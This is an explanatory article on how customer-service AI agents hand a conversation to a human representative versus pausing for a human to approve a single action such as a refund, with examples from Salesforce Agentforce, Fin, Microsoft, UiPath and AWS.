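# Handing a Conversation to a Human Versus Approving a Single AI Agent Action

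## What is the difference between handing over a conversation and approving an action?

A customer-service AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that talks with a company's customers and can also change things in the company's systems. It can look up an order, correct a delivery address or issue a refund. This ability to act separates it from an older chatbot. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots from its definition of an agent, which requires a model that decides what happens next and has the tools to do it.

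Companies can involve employees in an AI agent's work in two ways. In a *conversation handoff*, the agent stops replying and an employee takes over the conversation with the customer. In an *action approval*, an employee says yes or no to one step the agent is about to take, and the agent continues the conversation. Vendors often describe both in the same words, though the employee's job is very different in each.

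Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer relationships, now sells two such agents. Agentforce is Salesforce's own platform, on which a company builds an agent from its existing Salesforce data and automations. Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of the company that makes Fin, formerly called Intercom, on 10 September 2026. More than 30,000 companies use Fin, and its average resolution rate is 76%.

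### What an action is

A language model produces text, so to issue a refund, it writes a request in a fixed format that other software carries out. Programmers call the request a tool call, and Salesforce calls the task behind it an action. In Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference*, an action has a name, a description that the model reads when deciding whether to use it, a list of inputs, and a target, which is the automation or program that carries it out. Salesforce (2025), in a guide for companies setting up Agentforce, gives the example of looking up an order. The agent collects the input, which might be an email address or an order number, in conversation before it runs anything.

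An agent's request for a refund and the refund itself are separate steps, and an approval step pauses the run between them. *Guardrails and human review*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, gives the example of a support agent that tries to cancel order 123. The developer has marked the cancellation tool as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the software records an interruption instead of cancelling the order, and returns a saved state of the run. Once someone approves or rejects the call, the same run continues from that state, even if the decision comes much later. Until then, the cancellation is a *pending action*, which means the agent has filled in the details but nothing has happened yet.

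A handoff is simpler to implement than an approval. OpenAI lists passing a support ticket to a human as an ordinary agent tool, alongside sending an email or updating a customer record. The agent's part in the conversation ends once it has used that tool.

The three people involved are the customer, the representative, and the approver. The *representative* is an employee who talks with customers (Salesforce says "rep", Fin says "teammate"). The *approver* is an employee who decides on a pending action and may never talk to the customer. *Procedures* (2026), the launch note for Fin's approval step, gives the example of a finance manager who approves a refund from Slack, a workplace chat program. In a small company, one person may well do both jobs.

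General writing about AI agents tends to consider fewer people than customer service involves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies agents by how much they leave to their user. At one level, the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a risky point or needs consent. At a lower level of autonomy, the user works alongside the agent and can take control at any time. At both levels, the agent works for a single user. Customer service splits that role between the person talking to the agent, who wants the refund, and the person entitled to grant it, who works for the company that would pay.

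### One refund, two endings

In a hypothetical case, a customer wants a refund for a $480 coffee machine, but the refund window closed 12 days ago. The AI agent has checked the customer's identity, found the order, and hinted to the customer that an exception is likely. It has also prepared a $480 refund to the card used for the purchase, but it has no authority to waive the policy.

Suppose the company has set up its agent to hand such cases over. The agent tells the customer that a colleague will take over, then stops replying. The conversation goes into a queue and is assigned to a representative (in Salesforce, a system called Omni-Channel does this). She also receives a *context package*, which may contain the transcript or only a summary, some data fields, and a reason for the transfer. She has to work out what the customer wants, what the agent has already checked, and what it has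 led the customer to expect. Then she writes to the customer under her own name. If she has the authority, she grants the exception and issues the $480 herself, and the refund that the agent prepared never runs. If the customer next asks about an unrelated late delivery, she deals with that too.

Now suppose that the company requires approval for refunds outside the window. The agent tells the customer that it needs to check something, and waits. A finance manager gets a short request to approve or refuse the refund, which shows the customer, the order, the amount ($480) and how far outside the window it is (12 days). She may or may not read the conversation. She approves the refund, and the agent issues it as prepared and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The manager has spent about a minute on the request, and the customer may never learn her name. If she had refused, the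 agent would have had to deliver the refusal itself to a customer it had just encouraged.

The $480 reaches the same card either way. What differs is who holds the conversation when it does.

| | Conversation handoff | Action approval |
|---|---|---|
| What is transferred | The whole conversation | One decision about one pending action |
| Who speaks to the customer afterwards | The representative | The AI agent |
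| Who carries out the action | The representative, if anyone does | The AI agent, if the approver agrees |
| Does the agent resume? | No | Yes, normally after a refusal as well |
| What the person must know | The customer's problem, and everything the agent has checked, done and promised | What the action will do, which rule it breaks, and the grounds for an exception |
| What ends the person's involvement | The conversation closes, or a colleague takes it | The approver answers |

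Fin offers both handoffs and approvals as alternative steps in a Procedure, its term for a set sequence that the agent follows for one kind of request. Perrott's *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* contrasts the two. After "Handoff to team", Fin stops and a teammate handles the rest of the conversation. At "Loop in teammate", Fin pauses, waits for a decision and resumes. The approver can also use a button in the request to take over the conversation instead of answering. This *takeover* turns an approval into a handoff partway through.

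Handing over a conversation and approving an action solve different problems. OpenAI names two main triggers for bringing in a person: the agent keeps failing, for instance because it can't work out what the customer wants after several tries, or the action is risky, such as cancelling an order or authorizing a large refund. If the agent has misunderstood the customer, a manager's approval of its next step won't help much, and someone else needs to take over the conversation. In the coffee-machine case, the agent has understood the customer and only needs an answer on whether to go ahead.

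Salesforce's Agentforce has a *customer confirmation* setting that developers can use to require the customer's agreement before the agent runs an action. This guards against the agent misunderstanding the customer, but it cannot replace an employee's approval, because the customer would readily agree to a $480 refund.

### "Escalation" and other unreliable words

Almost every vendor calls some part of this "escalation", and they don't mean the same part.

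In customer service, "escalation" had a settled meaning before AI agents arrived. Fin's training course *The 4 building blocks of AI-first escalation* describes a frontline employee transferring the customer to a specialist, to whom the customer often had to explain everything again. In the course's newer usage, the AI agent transfers the customer to the company's own team. Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff* uses the word in much the same way, for the transfer of a phone call from the AI agent to a person. All of these are handoffs, as is the command for programmers in Intercom's *Escalate to a human*, which moves the customer to a teammate and closes the agent's own conversation.

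UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, uses "escalation" differently. UiPath's *Escalations* describes an escalation as a form that the agent fills in and sends to a person or group, who validate details, approve a step or help by hand. For each possible answer, the developer chooses whether the agent will continue or end. In the sample instruction, the agent must raise the escalation before it uses a certain tool, and include the details of the action it proposes. This is effectively an action approval, although the developer can make a refusal end the agent's run. So a rule like "escalate refunds outside the window" would send the coffee-machine customer to a representative in Salesforce's sense, while in UiPath's sense a manager would get a form and the agent would wait.

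Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, distinguishes approval, review and escalation in *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*. Approval is sign-off before a risky or irreversible action. Review is a check of the agent's output before it goes out. Escalation is the agent handing off because it is unsure, lacks context or has reached the limit of its permissions. Jira's agents mostly work on software projects, usually with no customer waiting, but the distinctions also apply fairly well to customer service. However, Atlassian's version of escalation, in which an agent in difficulty should "pause and ask or route to a person", combines two events that are separate in customer service, where an agent that asks a colleague a question is still handling the customer's conversation.

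The clearest example of the confusion between the two is a single menu in Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*. A company writes an "escalation rule" and then chooses whether Fin will "Hand over" or "Ask for input" when the rule applies. With "Hand over", the team gets the conversation. With "Ask for input", Fin holds back its answer, shows a teammate the draft and what it needs to know, and then sends the final reply itself. (Atlassian would probably call this review, because the teammate is looking at a draft message.) Intercom recommends "Ask for input" for cases in which the team has been taking over conversations only to confirm something, so an escalation rule can be used to prevent escalation in the older sense of handing over the conversation.

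Who writes the next message to the customer is a better test for telling the two routes apart than whether the customer notices. Perrott writes that the approval step is invisible to the customer, but this slightly oversimplifies. In the sample exchange on the same help page, Fin tells the customer that it needs to check with a teammate. After a teammate has answered an "Ask for input" request, customers in the web chat also see "Reviewed by" and the teammate's first name under Fin's reply.

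Like "escalation", the terms "handoff" and "human in the loop" have more than one meaning. In OpenAI's guide, "handoff" often means one AI agent passing the work to another, with no employee involved. "Human in the loop" is used even more loosely. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* applies it to an employee confirming their own request for time off, which is equivalent to customer confirmation. Scott Brinker, who writes the marketing-technology newsletter chiefmartec, would reserve the phrase for an agent that pauses until a person decides. He proposes "human at the edge" for an agent that handles routine cases and sends the exceptions to a person. His distinction is close to the one between approval and handoff. Brinker also complains that "human in the loop" reduces human involvement to a yes-or-no matter, so it covers both an intern who spends 15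 seconds ticking a box and an expert who spends 45 minutes on an ambiguous decision.

Strictly speaking, an action approval requires an employee to decide, but the word "approval" is also used when no human is involved. Fin's launch note says companies can have another AI agent act as the approver, and OpenAI describes a pause in which "a person or policy" can approve or reject.

The loose vocabulary also affects the statistics. According to Fin's course, every conversation ends in one of two ways: Fin resolves it with no humans involved, or Fin escalates it. An approved refund fits neither description. According to Perrott, Fin records a normal resolution when the teammate answers the approval request in time. The $480 refund would then count as resolved if the finance manager approved it, but as escalated if a representative took over the conversation and granted the same exception. Fin's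 76% may therefore include conversations in which an employee made the key decision. To know how often its agent manages without staff, a company would have to count approvals separately.

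## How does a conversation pass from an AI agent to a representative?

In Agentforce, the AI agent starts the transfer, and Omni-Channel finds a representative to take the conversation. Handoffs go wrong most often when the agent has left the conversation but no representative has joined it.

### A handoff, step by step

Salesforce's setup guide shows how to build a complete handoff for an invented company, Makana Medical Devices, whose agent answers customers in a web chat. The agent gets its conversations through Omni-Channel, much as an employee would. When a customer opens the chat, Salesforce creates a record called a messaging session. An *Omni-Channel flow*, a routing program that an administrator draws as a diagram, looks up the customer by email address and then sends the session to the agent with an action called Route Work. A separate outbound flow uses the same action to route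 the conversation away from the agent.

With Makana's setup, the coffee-machine customer would reach a representative like this:

1. The customer asks for a person, or the conversation becomes complex or sensitive. The agent switches to its Escalation topic. (A topic is a set of instructions and actions for one kind of request.)
2. The agent sends a fixed message, which in Makana's case says that it is checking whether any representatives are available.
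3. The outbound flow counts the representatives who are online for the queue.
4. If there is at least one, the flow uses Route Work to put the session in the queue, along with the conversation history.
5. Omni-Channel picks a representative. Makana chooses a setting called "Least Active", and counts each chat as 25% of a representative's capacity, so one person can have four chats at once.
6. The representative accepts the chat in a sidebar, opens the session record and writes to the customer.

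A flow can also send the conversation to a particular representative or to another AI agent. Companies that route by skill can reserve refund exceptions for people trained to judge them.

Once Route Work runs in step 4, the conversation does not automatically return to the agent, even if the session then sits in the queue. In a question-and-answer session on the Winter '26 release, Salesforce product managers explained that the conversation falls back to the agent only if the outbound flow finishes without using Route Work. A customer who has just heard that an exception is likely may have more questions, but nobody is there to answer them during the wait.

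All of this needs the Enhanced version of Omni-Channel. Salesforce scheduled the older Standard version to end in June 2026, according to *Standard Omni-Channel End of Life*, a post on UnofficialSF, a website where Salesforce product staff write about their features. According to another post there, Omni-Channel orders a queue first by priority number, then by any deadline the company has set for accepting the work, and finally by how long each item has waited. Without deadlines or different priorities, the customer who has waited longest goes first.

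### What triggers the transfer

By default, a customer can get transferred to a representative just by asking. According to Salesforce's article on phone handoffs, a classifier assigns each thing the customer says to a topic, and it matches "I need to talk to a human" to the Escalation topic. A hidden action then starts the outbound flow immediately. The agent skips any instructions the company has written in the topic, so it can't ask for an order number or open a case before the transfer.

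In Makana's setup, the Escalation topic includes an instruction to ask for the customer's email address if the agent doesn't already have it. But if chat works the way the phone article describes, the agent would follow that instruction only after a failed transfer, when it needs the address to log a case. A company that wants the address before the handoff should test whether its agent asks for it then.

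Developers can get more control by setting the canEscalate field to true on a topic's record. The topic's own instructions can then specify when the handoff may run. In one Salesforce example, the agent may transfer the call only after the customer has provided an email address. In another, it must first create a case, which is a lasting record of the customer's problem. Neither requirement would add much work to the coffee-machine refund, since the agent has already identified the customer. A case would also preserve the request if the customer gave up waiting.

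Salesforce says that this turns the agent into a "gatekeeper", and lists fewer transfers among the benefits. Fewer transfers benefit the company, but perhaps not a customer who has asked for a person and gets a question instead. The control is also weaker than it looks, because the email rule is an English instruction to a language model, and nothing in the example stops the transfer if the model doesn't follow it.

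The same article describes a setup without gatekeeping, called "smart routing", in which the agent works only as a dispatcher. The agent has a single topic that covers every request, and the topic's only instruction is to transfer the caller.

Firmer rules are possible in Agent Script, a language that combines fixed conditions with instructions in plain English. It belongs to a newer tool for building agents, which Salesforce's *Legacy Guide* has recommended over the older one since December 2025. The vocabulary has changed too: Salesforce's *Agentforce Technical Release Readiness* (2026) lists the renaming of topics as "subagents" among April's changes. A script for the coffee-machine shop, adapted from Salesforce's samples, might include this:

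```
connection messaging:
    escalation_message: "Let me see if a colleague is free."
    outbound_route_type: "OmniChannelFlow"
    outbound_route_name: "refund_exceptions"

subagent refunds:
    reasoning:
        instructions:
            | If the refund window has closed, use {!@actions.get_person}.
        actions:
            get_person: @utils.escalate
                description: "Transfers the customer to a colleague"
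                available when @variables.in_business_hours
```

The top block is the connection, which holds the message the customer sees before the transfer and the name of the outbound flow that routes the conversation. The lower block gives the agent a tool called `get_person`, which runs Salesforce's built-in command `utils.escalate`. According to Salesforce, this command works only if the script has an active Omni-Channel connection. The instruction and the description are text for the model.

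The software, not the model, checks the last line. When an "available when" condition is false, the model doesn't see the action and can't call it. In one test of Salesforce's *AvailableWhenFiltering*, a sample agent for managing support tickets, a user asks to escalate a low-priority ticket. The agent replies that only high-priority tickets qualify and suggests other things it could do. Similarly, the shop's agent could not start a transfer at 3 a.m., however hard the customer pressed, but it could still explain why and offer something else.

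Such a condition can also exclude the wrong people. The sample router in Salesforce's *Agent Script Blocks* offers the handoff only during business hours and only to customers the agent has verified. Customers who can't pass the identity check may well need a person more than anyone, but the agent will never offer them one. A company that copies the sample should give those customers another way to reach a person.

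The wording of the message in the connection block also matters, because the agent sends it before anyone knows whether the transfer will work. In Salesforce's sample message, the agent says it is connecting the customer to the next available representative. In Makana's, the agent says only that it is checking, which is still true if nobody is available.

Builders also run into the opposite problem, a handoff that should start and doesn't. In a post on Salesforce's Trailhead forum, a builder named Orbe describes an agent that finishes its task, says it will transfer the customer and asks if that is okay. The customer answers "yes" or "ok", and nothing happens. The transfer does work if the customer types "escalate", so the outbound flow is fine. The only reply suggests that the trigger reacts to explicit requests and advises adding words like "yes" and "sure" to the instructions.

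This comes from one forum post, and the diagnosis is untested, but it fits the default mechanism. A bare "yes" doesn't look like a request for a human, so a classifier could easily leave it in the current topic. Adding "yes" as a general trigger seems risky, since customers say yes to many questions. It is probably safer to put the escalation command in the same topic as the offer, so the model can act on the customer's answer there. Both canEscalate and Agent Script allow this.

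### A supervisor's transfer

A supervisor can also start the handoff, without waiting for the customer or the agent to do so. Until early 2025, according to UnofficialSF's *Announcing Live AI Agent Monitoring for Supervisors*, conversations that needed help went straight from the AI agent to a representative without involving supervisors. The Spring '25 release gave supervisors a tab that lists the AI agents' active conversations. A "Monitor" button opens the live transcript of any conversation. "Transfer to Rep" removes the agent from the conversation and starts the same outbound flow that the agent would have used.

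A supervisor reading along can step in when the agent implies that the customer will get a refund it has no authority to give. No other trigger covers this case, because a customer who is happy with the answer has no reason to ask for a person, and the agent may not detect its mistake.

Supervisors can't read every conversation, so administrators can give the agent an action that raises a flag for the supervisor. They describe in plain English what should trigger a flag, such as a refund request or frustrated language. The agent stays in the conversation after raising a flag. In one UnofficialSF example, an airline customer is annoyed that the fare doesn't include a checked bag. The supervisor reads the transcript, sees that the customer is angry about the fee, not the agent, and lets the agent go on to sell the bag. Flags bring back some dependence on the model, though, because the agent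 has to recognize the situation before raising one.

At launch, the tab covered only messaging. ITPro's *Salesforce targets unified customer support automation with Agentforce Contact Center* reports that staff can also follow live AI conversations, with transcripts, in Salesforce's newer contact-center product.

"Transfer to Rep" removes the AI agent from the conversation before the flow looks for a representative, a weakness that the agent's own transfer doesn't share. UnofficialSF's post doesn't cover what happens if the flow finds nobody, so a supervisor should check who is online before pressing the button.

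### When nobody is there to take it

Makana's setup works reasonably well out of hours. The outbound flow finds no representatives online and ends without using Route Work, so the agent stays in the conversation. Salesforce then returns the agent to its Escalation topic with a note that the transfer failed. The agent can use only that topic for its next reply, so a company can be confident that the agent will take the topic's instructions into account. Makana instructs it to acknowledge the problem and offer to log a case. If the customer accepts, the agent creates the case and gives them its number. If it can't create the case, it has to tell the customer.

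But the agent can try to transfer a conversation only once per session. Salesforce's product managers gave the example of a service center that opens at nine. A customer who asks for a person at 8:59 gets the fallback, and if they ask again at 9:01, the platform blocks the transfer, even though representatives are now at their desks. The product managers said the limit stops customers from trying ten or twenty times and confusing the agent, and that Salesforce had considered changing it.

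Adding a business-hours condition to the script should avoid this problem. At 8:59 the transfer tool isn't available to the agent, so the agent doesn't attempt a transfer and uses nothing up. Agentforce starts from the script's router with every new customer message, so the tool could appear at 9:01 if something has updated the business-hours variable by then. A company can also have the agent check for available staff before it tries to transfer anyone. The agent then avoids promising a transfer and having to apologize, but the company has to keep the same logic in two places.

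Busy periods are harder to handle than closed ones. Makana's flow checks whether at least one representative is online, but those online may all be busy. Salesforce's *Automate This! — Optimize Omni-Channel Waterfall Routing*, in which the administrator Brandon Van Galder describes a setup for an older chat product, says the availability check includes representatives who are already at full capacity. Suppose Makana has two representatives online, each at their limit of four chats. When a ninth customer asks for a person, the check returns two, so the flow uses Route Work and the AI agent leaves the conversation. The customer then waits in a queue until one of the eight chats ends, without the agent, which could have kept helping in the meantime.

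Van Galder solved this by comparing capacity with current work. His representatives could each take two chats, so his flow multiplied the number online by two and routed the chat only if the result was greater than the number of open chats. Makana would multiply by four. With two representatives online and eight open chats, capacity would only equal the number of open chats, so the flow would end without Route Work and the AI agent would stay in the conversation. That failed attempt would still use up the customer's one transfer for the session, even if a representative became free a minute later. Queueing may be better when the wait is short, and a flow could decide using the waiting time that the availability check can also estimate.

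Even a representative with room for another chat may not accept it. In Van Galder's setup, a representative who declined a chat or let it time out was automatically switched to "Busy". The chat stayed in the same queue if other representatives were available, but could otherwise be lost. He built a second flow to reroute such chats, but reports that it later stopped working for declined and timed-out chats. It still worked when a representative disconnected or changed status.

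UnofficialSF describes the same problem in the current product. A customer in a web chat can watch a spinning wheel for 15 or 20 minutes because representatives have gone into an emergency meeting or finished their shift before clearing the queue. The post suggests a timer that triggers a flow after, for example, 10 minutes of waiting. The flow moves the session to another queue, to an ordinary chatbot or back to an Agentforce agent. Salesforce's flows had no action for closing a session, so the post recommends a "janitor" bot that only apologizes and ends the chat.

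The timer can run up to five minutes late on a busy system. If the bot's fallback queue is the one where the customer is already waiting, the session doesn't move. Re-routing also fails in some circumstances, and the post advises setting a second timer to catch those sessions while Salesforce works on a fix.

A flow can also break before it has routed anything. Salesforce's *Support Agentforce Service Agents* describes what happens when another vendor's contact-center software does the routing. Salesforce tells the vendor's software which outbound flow to run. The vendor runs it, records the representative or queue that might take the conversation, and reports whether the routing succeeded. If the transfer to the flow fails, the vendor can send the conversation to a fallback queue. For companies that route with Omni-Channel, the same page states only that Salesforce handles the routing automatically,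 so they would have to break a flow on purpose in a test system to find out what their customers would see.

If a company counts a handoff as complete when the conversation enters the queue, a customer who gives up after 15 minutes is recorded the same way as one who got help. UnofficialSF suggests counting how often each conversation joined a queue and how often a representative accepted it. If the first number is higher and the customer ended the chat, the customer abandoned it. Salesforce planned to record abandoned conversations automatically from October 2025.

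### How Microsoft does it

Companies build agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and their representatives can work in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's counterpart to Salesforce's customer-service software. Every Copilot Studio agent has a topic called Escalate, according to Microsoft's *Transfer conversations to agents by using Omnichannel for Customer Service*, and a phrase such as "speak to agent" triggers it. A builder can also send the conversation to Escalate from any other topic, which would cover a customer who says "yes" to an offered transfer. Copilot Studio can also hand conversations to several competing systems, including Salesforce.

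Microsoft's *Configure Azure agents to escalate and end conversations* explains how Dynamics 365 handles escalations from agents that programmers build on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The agent sends its escalation request with a set of labeled values. Dynamics 365 stores them and runs its routing rules again. In Microsoft's example, the agent labels the handoff's topic "CreditCard", and a rule sends conversations with that label to a matching queue. The coffee-machine shop could label refund exceptions in the same way. A representative then accepts the request, sees the transcript and continues the conversation.

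The two companies' examples differ most when the office is closed. Makana's flow leaves the customer with the AI agent. Microsoft's Dynamics 365 checks whether a queue is over its limits only after the agent has escalated, and by default it still assigns requests made outside operating hours to the queue. This is reasonable for a text message that the customer expects someone to answer in the morning, but much less reasonable for a live web chat. Administrators can change the default, and they can also set a maximum waiting time, as Microsoft's *Manage queue availability* describes. After that time, Dynamics 365 moves the conversation to another queue, ends it or arranges a callback, depending on the channel. The customer still has to wait until the limit even if no suitable representative is working, and Microsoft is previewing a feature to address this.

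Dynamics 365 also has a consult mode, in which a representative asks a colleague for advice while keeping the conversation. According to Microsoft's page on Azure agents, "AI agents aren't supported in consult mode." An agent that only needs a yes or no on the $480 refund therefore has to hand over the whole conversation, unless its developers build an approval step some other way.

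## How does a person approve one action while the agent keeps the conversation?

An approval step lets an AI agent get a person's answer while keeping the conversation, roughly as consult mode in Dynamics 365 lets a representative ask a colleague without giving up the customer. In most versions, as in OpenAI's order-cancellation example, the software pauses before carrying out the action and saves its place, a person answers a request, and the agent resumes with the answer.

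The software saves its place because the person approving the action may not respond right away. A model can prepare the coffee-machine refund in seconds, but the finance manager may be in a meeting until four. Agno, a toolkit for programming agents, writes a pending record to a database when a run pauses, and continues the run only after an administrator resolves that record. Sample code from Cloudflare, whose cloud service can run agents, lets an expense claim wait up to seven days for approval.

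When the agent resumes after a person approves an action, it has to carry out exactly that action. If the model started afresh, it might, for example, prepare a refund for a different amount. Conductor, open-source software for running multi-step processes, therefore resumes the agent by the ID of the saved run.

Even the exact action the manager was asked to approve may be wrong by the time she approves it. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, lists "The world moves on while you wait" among the problems that remain after a developer has made an agent's run survive interruptions. While the manager is in her meeting, a representative might refund the coffee machine by another route. Cloudflare's sample checks the expense before the wait but not after. A refund process should look up the order again after the wait and use a refund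 command that is safe to repeat. Salesforce's guide to integration patterns for agents includes a command that returns the ID of the first refund instead of paying again if the agent calls it twice for the same order.

Some things that companies call approvals don't stop the agent from acting. Bertram (2026), in *Azure Human Approvals*, imagines three teams that all say their agents need human approval. One team posts a card in Microsoft Teams, but no workflow is waiting for the answer. Another has a yes-or-no field that the calling software fills in by itself. The third team's run stops before the tool call and resumes only when an identified person decides. Bertram counts only the third as an approval gate. This test is useful for any product but a little too strict, because only the action, such as a refund, has to wait. In some systems the agent can keep talking in the meantime.

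### Fin's approval step

In Fin, a company adds the approval to a Procedure as a step named "Loop in teammate / agent". A Procedure for the coffee-machine case might look like this, in simplified form:

```
Look up the order
Loop in teammate / agent:
    "The refund window closed 12 days ago. Can I refund $480?"
    Response to collect: Approved (True/False), Reason (Text)
Read attribute: Approved, Reason
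IF Approved is True
    Issue the refund
ELSE
    Tell the customer that the request was declined, and why
```

The company writes the question in advance, as if briefing a colleague. The teammate sees it on a card headed "Fin requires your decision", above any data that Fin looked up earlier in the Procedure. The teammate answers by filling in the response fields. According to Perrott, a builder can't save the step without at least one field, and the Procedure can't go live without a time limit for the answer.

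The card appears in the Intercom inbox. A company can also send it to a Slack channel, where teammates can answer without opening Intercom. If several people see the request, Fin takes the first answer, even if others disagree.

The "Read attribute" line is easy to overlook, but without it Fin can't use the teammate's answer in any later step. Fin resumes after any submitted answer, including a no, so an IF/ELSE branch is needed to block the refund when the answer is no. If the builder put the refund straight after the question, Fin would pay the $480 that the manager had just refused.

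A Procedure with a branch but no "Read attribute" step has a different fault, because the condition has no answer to test. In the version above, a missing answer should lead to the ELSE branch, so the company would refuse the customer a refund even if the manager had said yes. The company can correct that mistake. If the condition were reversed ("IF Approved is False, decline, ELSE refund"), the customer would presumably get the refund without the manager's approval. It is safer to put the refund in the branch that needs an explicit yes.

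Builders can test this in a simulation by entering the teammate's answer beforehand. Perrott's example is "Approved: true". With that value, the refund goes through even if a branch is missing, so the builder should also run the simulation with "false". If the builder leaves a required value blank, Fin treats the step as timed out.

The same step can also be used to have a person carry out the action, with Fin only reporting it. Fin suggests this as a stand-in when a company hasn't yet connected Fin to its refund system. A teammate issues the refund by hand, then submits the form. In another of Perrott's examples, a customer wants to reset two-factor authentication, and the reviewer has to verify the customer's identity and switch off the old enrollment before responding. The question on the card should make clear whether the reviewer is being asked to approve the action or perform it. If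 the manager thinks Fin will issue the refund, but the Procedure is written as though she already has, the customer will be promised a refund that nobody issues.

Fin keeps the conversation during the wait, but if the coffee-machine customer asks about a late delivery, it won't reply until the teammate has acted or the time limit has passed. Fin may temporarily assign the conversation to the reviewer, but in the setup that Perrott recommends, the conversation still counts as managed by the bot. The company's deadlines for staff replies therefore don't start, and its automatic reminders about unresponsive teammates don't go out. Because a customer could be waiting on a manager without triggering the usual alerts, the step's own time limit is more important than it looks.

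Fin can also send the request by webhook, an automatic message from one program to another's web address. Companies with the standalone version of Fin can receive requests only this way. The message contains the question, the blank fields, some recent messages and a callback address. The company's system posts the decision to that address, and Fin resumes. All of a company's Procedures share one delivery address, so a mistake in changing it would affect every approval.

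The receiving system can show the request to a person or answer it by its own rules. If it answers by itself, Fin's run still stops, but no person has approved the action, as with Bertram's self-completed yes-or-no field. It may also be hard to find out later who decided. A teammate's answer in the inbox stays in the conversation as a note, but Intercom has no reports on individual decisions made through the standalone webhook, so the company has to keep its own log. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends logging the time and the reviewer's identity, and Conductor's documentation adds the policy version and what the approver saw.

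### Whom Agentforce asks

Salesforce has owned Fin since September, but Agentforce handles approval differently.

The closest setting in Agentforce is customer confirmation, which Salesforce's script reference lists as `require_user_confirmation`. The person using the agent confirms the action, whether that is a customer using what Salesforce calls a *service agent* or an employee using an *employee agent* inside the company's Salesforce system.

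Salesforce's *Exercise 3*, part of a training course on building an agent for account managers, shows how an employee can approve an agent's actions. The agent can escalate, comment on or close a support case. The builder turns on confirmation for all three actions, so the agent restates the case and the intended change, then waits for the account manager to agree.

When an account manager agrees to a refund, she is still confirming her own request. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* explains that an employee agent runs the action under the identity of the person who typed the request. A finance manager's confirmation is effectively an approval, but if a new representative confirms, nobody else has looked at the refund. A service agent runs the action under its own identity, so the action itself has to check that the customer has proved who they are and that the order belongs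 to them.

Salesforce tells developers who package actions for other companies to require confirmation for actions that change data and for sensitive steps such as sending an email on the user's behalf. The aim is to prevent what OWASP, an organization that publishes security guidance, calls "excessive agency".

*Exercise 3* adds that confirmation doesn't stop the agent "from doing the wrong thing", such as escalating the same case twice. Its solution is a variable that Agentforce sets to true after the first escalation. The model then receives a different instruction, which tells it not to escalate the case again. The software reliably picks the instruction, but this prevents a second escalation only if the model follows it.

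### Building a manager's approval in Agentforce

A company that wants a manager to approve a service agent's refund has to use Salesforce's general approval tools, and the agent can't wait for the manager's answer. According to Salesforce's integration guide, an agent acting on its own can run only *autolaunched* flows, which have no screens for a person to fill in. A call to an outside system can last at most 120 seconds, and the agent doesn't handle the customer's next message until it finishes its current turn. Few managers would answer every request within two minutes, so the agent has to submit the request and continue the conversation.

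For the coffee machine, that could work as follows:

1. The agent runs an action whose flow creates a refund request, a record with the order, the amount ($480), the reason and the status "pending". The flow returns the record's number.
2. The new record starts an approval process.
3. The agent gives the customer the number and explains that a manager will decide. It can now answer other questions.
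4. The finance manager approves or rejects the request, and the process saves her decision on the record.
5. If she approved it, a background step issues the refund.
6. A separate message tells the customer the result.

Salesforce has the parts needed for a person to approve one action while the agent keeps the conversation. Salesforce Time's *How to Use the Submit for Approval Action in Flow* describes how a flow can submit a record for approval by its ID. Companies can also use Salesforce's newer flow approval processes, which can start automatically when a record changes, according to Salesforce's blog for administrators. Salesforce Ben, a website for people who work with Salesforce products, shows how an approval step captures a manager's decision and how a flow saves the outcome to a field. The approval step uses a screen, which is fine because the manager is the person viewing it.

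Salesforce's demonstration of its Summer '25 release includes a close model for the background step. After a reviewer approves a sales opportunity, the approval process runs an autolaunched flow that creates the customer in NetSuite, a separate business system. Another part of the demonstration also combines approval with an agent, but the flow calls the agent rather than the reverse. The flow calls a pricing agent, sends the proposed discount to a manager, and, after she approves it, updates the record and emails the customer the offer. This is simpler to build because the flow controls the whole process, but the agent isn't talking to a customer.

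The six-step version would fail Bertram's test because nothing suspends the agent. The refund still waits for approval, as long as only the approval process can issue it. Unlike with Fin, the agent can answer a question about a late delivery in the meantime, but it doesn't automatically learn the result. If the customer is still in the chat when the manager decides, the agent has to look up the record. If the customer has left, the company needs another way to reach them.

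The wording of the action's description also matters, because the model reads it. Salesforce's guide warns against describing this kind of action as one that confirms delivery, since the agent has confirmation only that the system accepted the request. If the company describes the action as "issues a refund", the agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way before the manager has opened the request. "Submits a refund for a manager's approval" would be a much safer description.

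Salesforce doesn't seem to offer a ready-made way for a person to approve one action while a service agent keeps the conversation yet. Its script reference lists eight properties for an action, and only `require_user_confirmation` concerns consent. Releasebot's *Agentforce Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Salesforce's release notes, doesn't list such a feature among the changes up to 22 November. This isn't conclusive, because the notes summarize the changes to Agent Script in one line.

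The nearest built-in feature is for sales. According to Salesforce Ben, a company can now have staff approve emails from its Lead Nurturing agent, which writes to potential customers. Staff can review every email, only the first one to each person, or those that a custom flow selects. A company would also want a custom flow for refunds, so that only exceptions go to the manager.

A more general way to approve actions may be coming. *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September Salesforce introduced a way to run agents that can work towards a goal for weeks. Salesforce promises "built-in checkpoints" that keep people in control. A company considering these agents should ask whether the agent waits at each checkpoint for someone to approve the action or only sends a progress report.

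### Amazon's two patterns

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents on Amazon's cloud, has two built-in ways to pause. They differ in who carries out the action afterwards.

With *user confirmation*, the developer's application receives the name of the function the agent is about to run and the values the agent has filled in. The application shows these to the user with "Confirm" and "Reject" buttons. If the user confirms, the agent runs the function with those values.

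With *return of control*, the agent prepares the action and passes it to the application. The user can edit the details in a form before the application carries out the action. In AWS's example, an employee asks for three days off, notices that the request starts on a Sunday, and corrects the date before submitting.

AWS designed both examples for the agent's own user, as Salesforce did with its confirmation setting. But both patterns send the details to the company's application first, so a developer could presumably show them to a finance manager instead of the customer. With user confirmation, the manager could only accept or refuse the $480, while return of control would let her offer the customer $240 instead.

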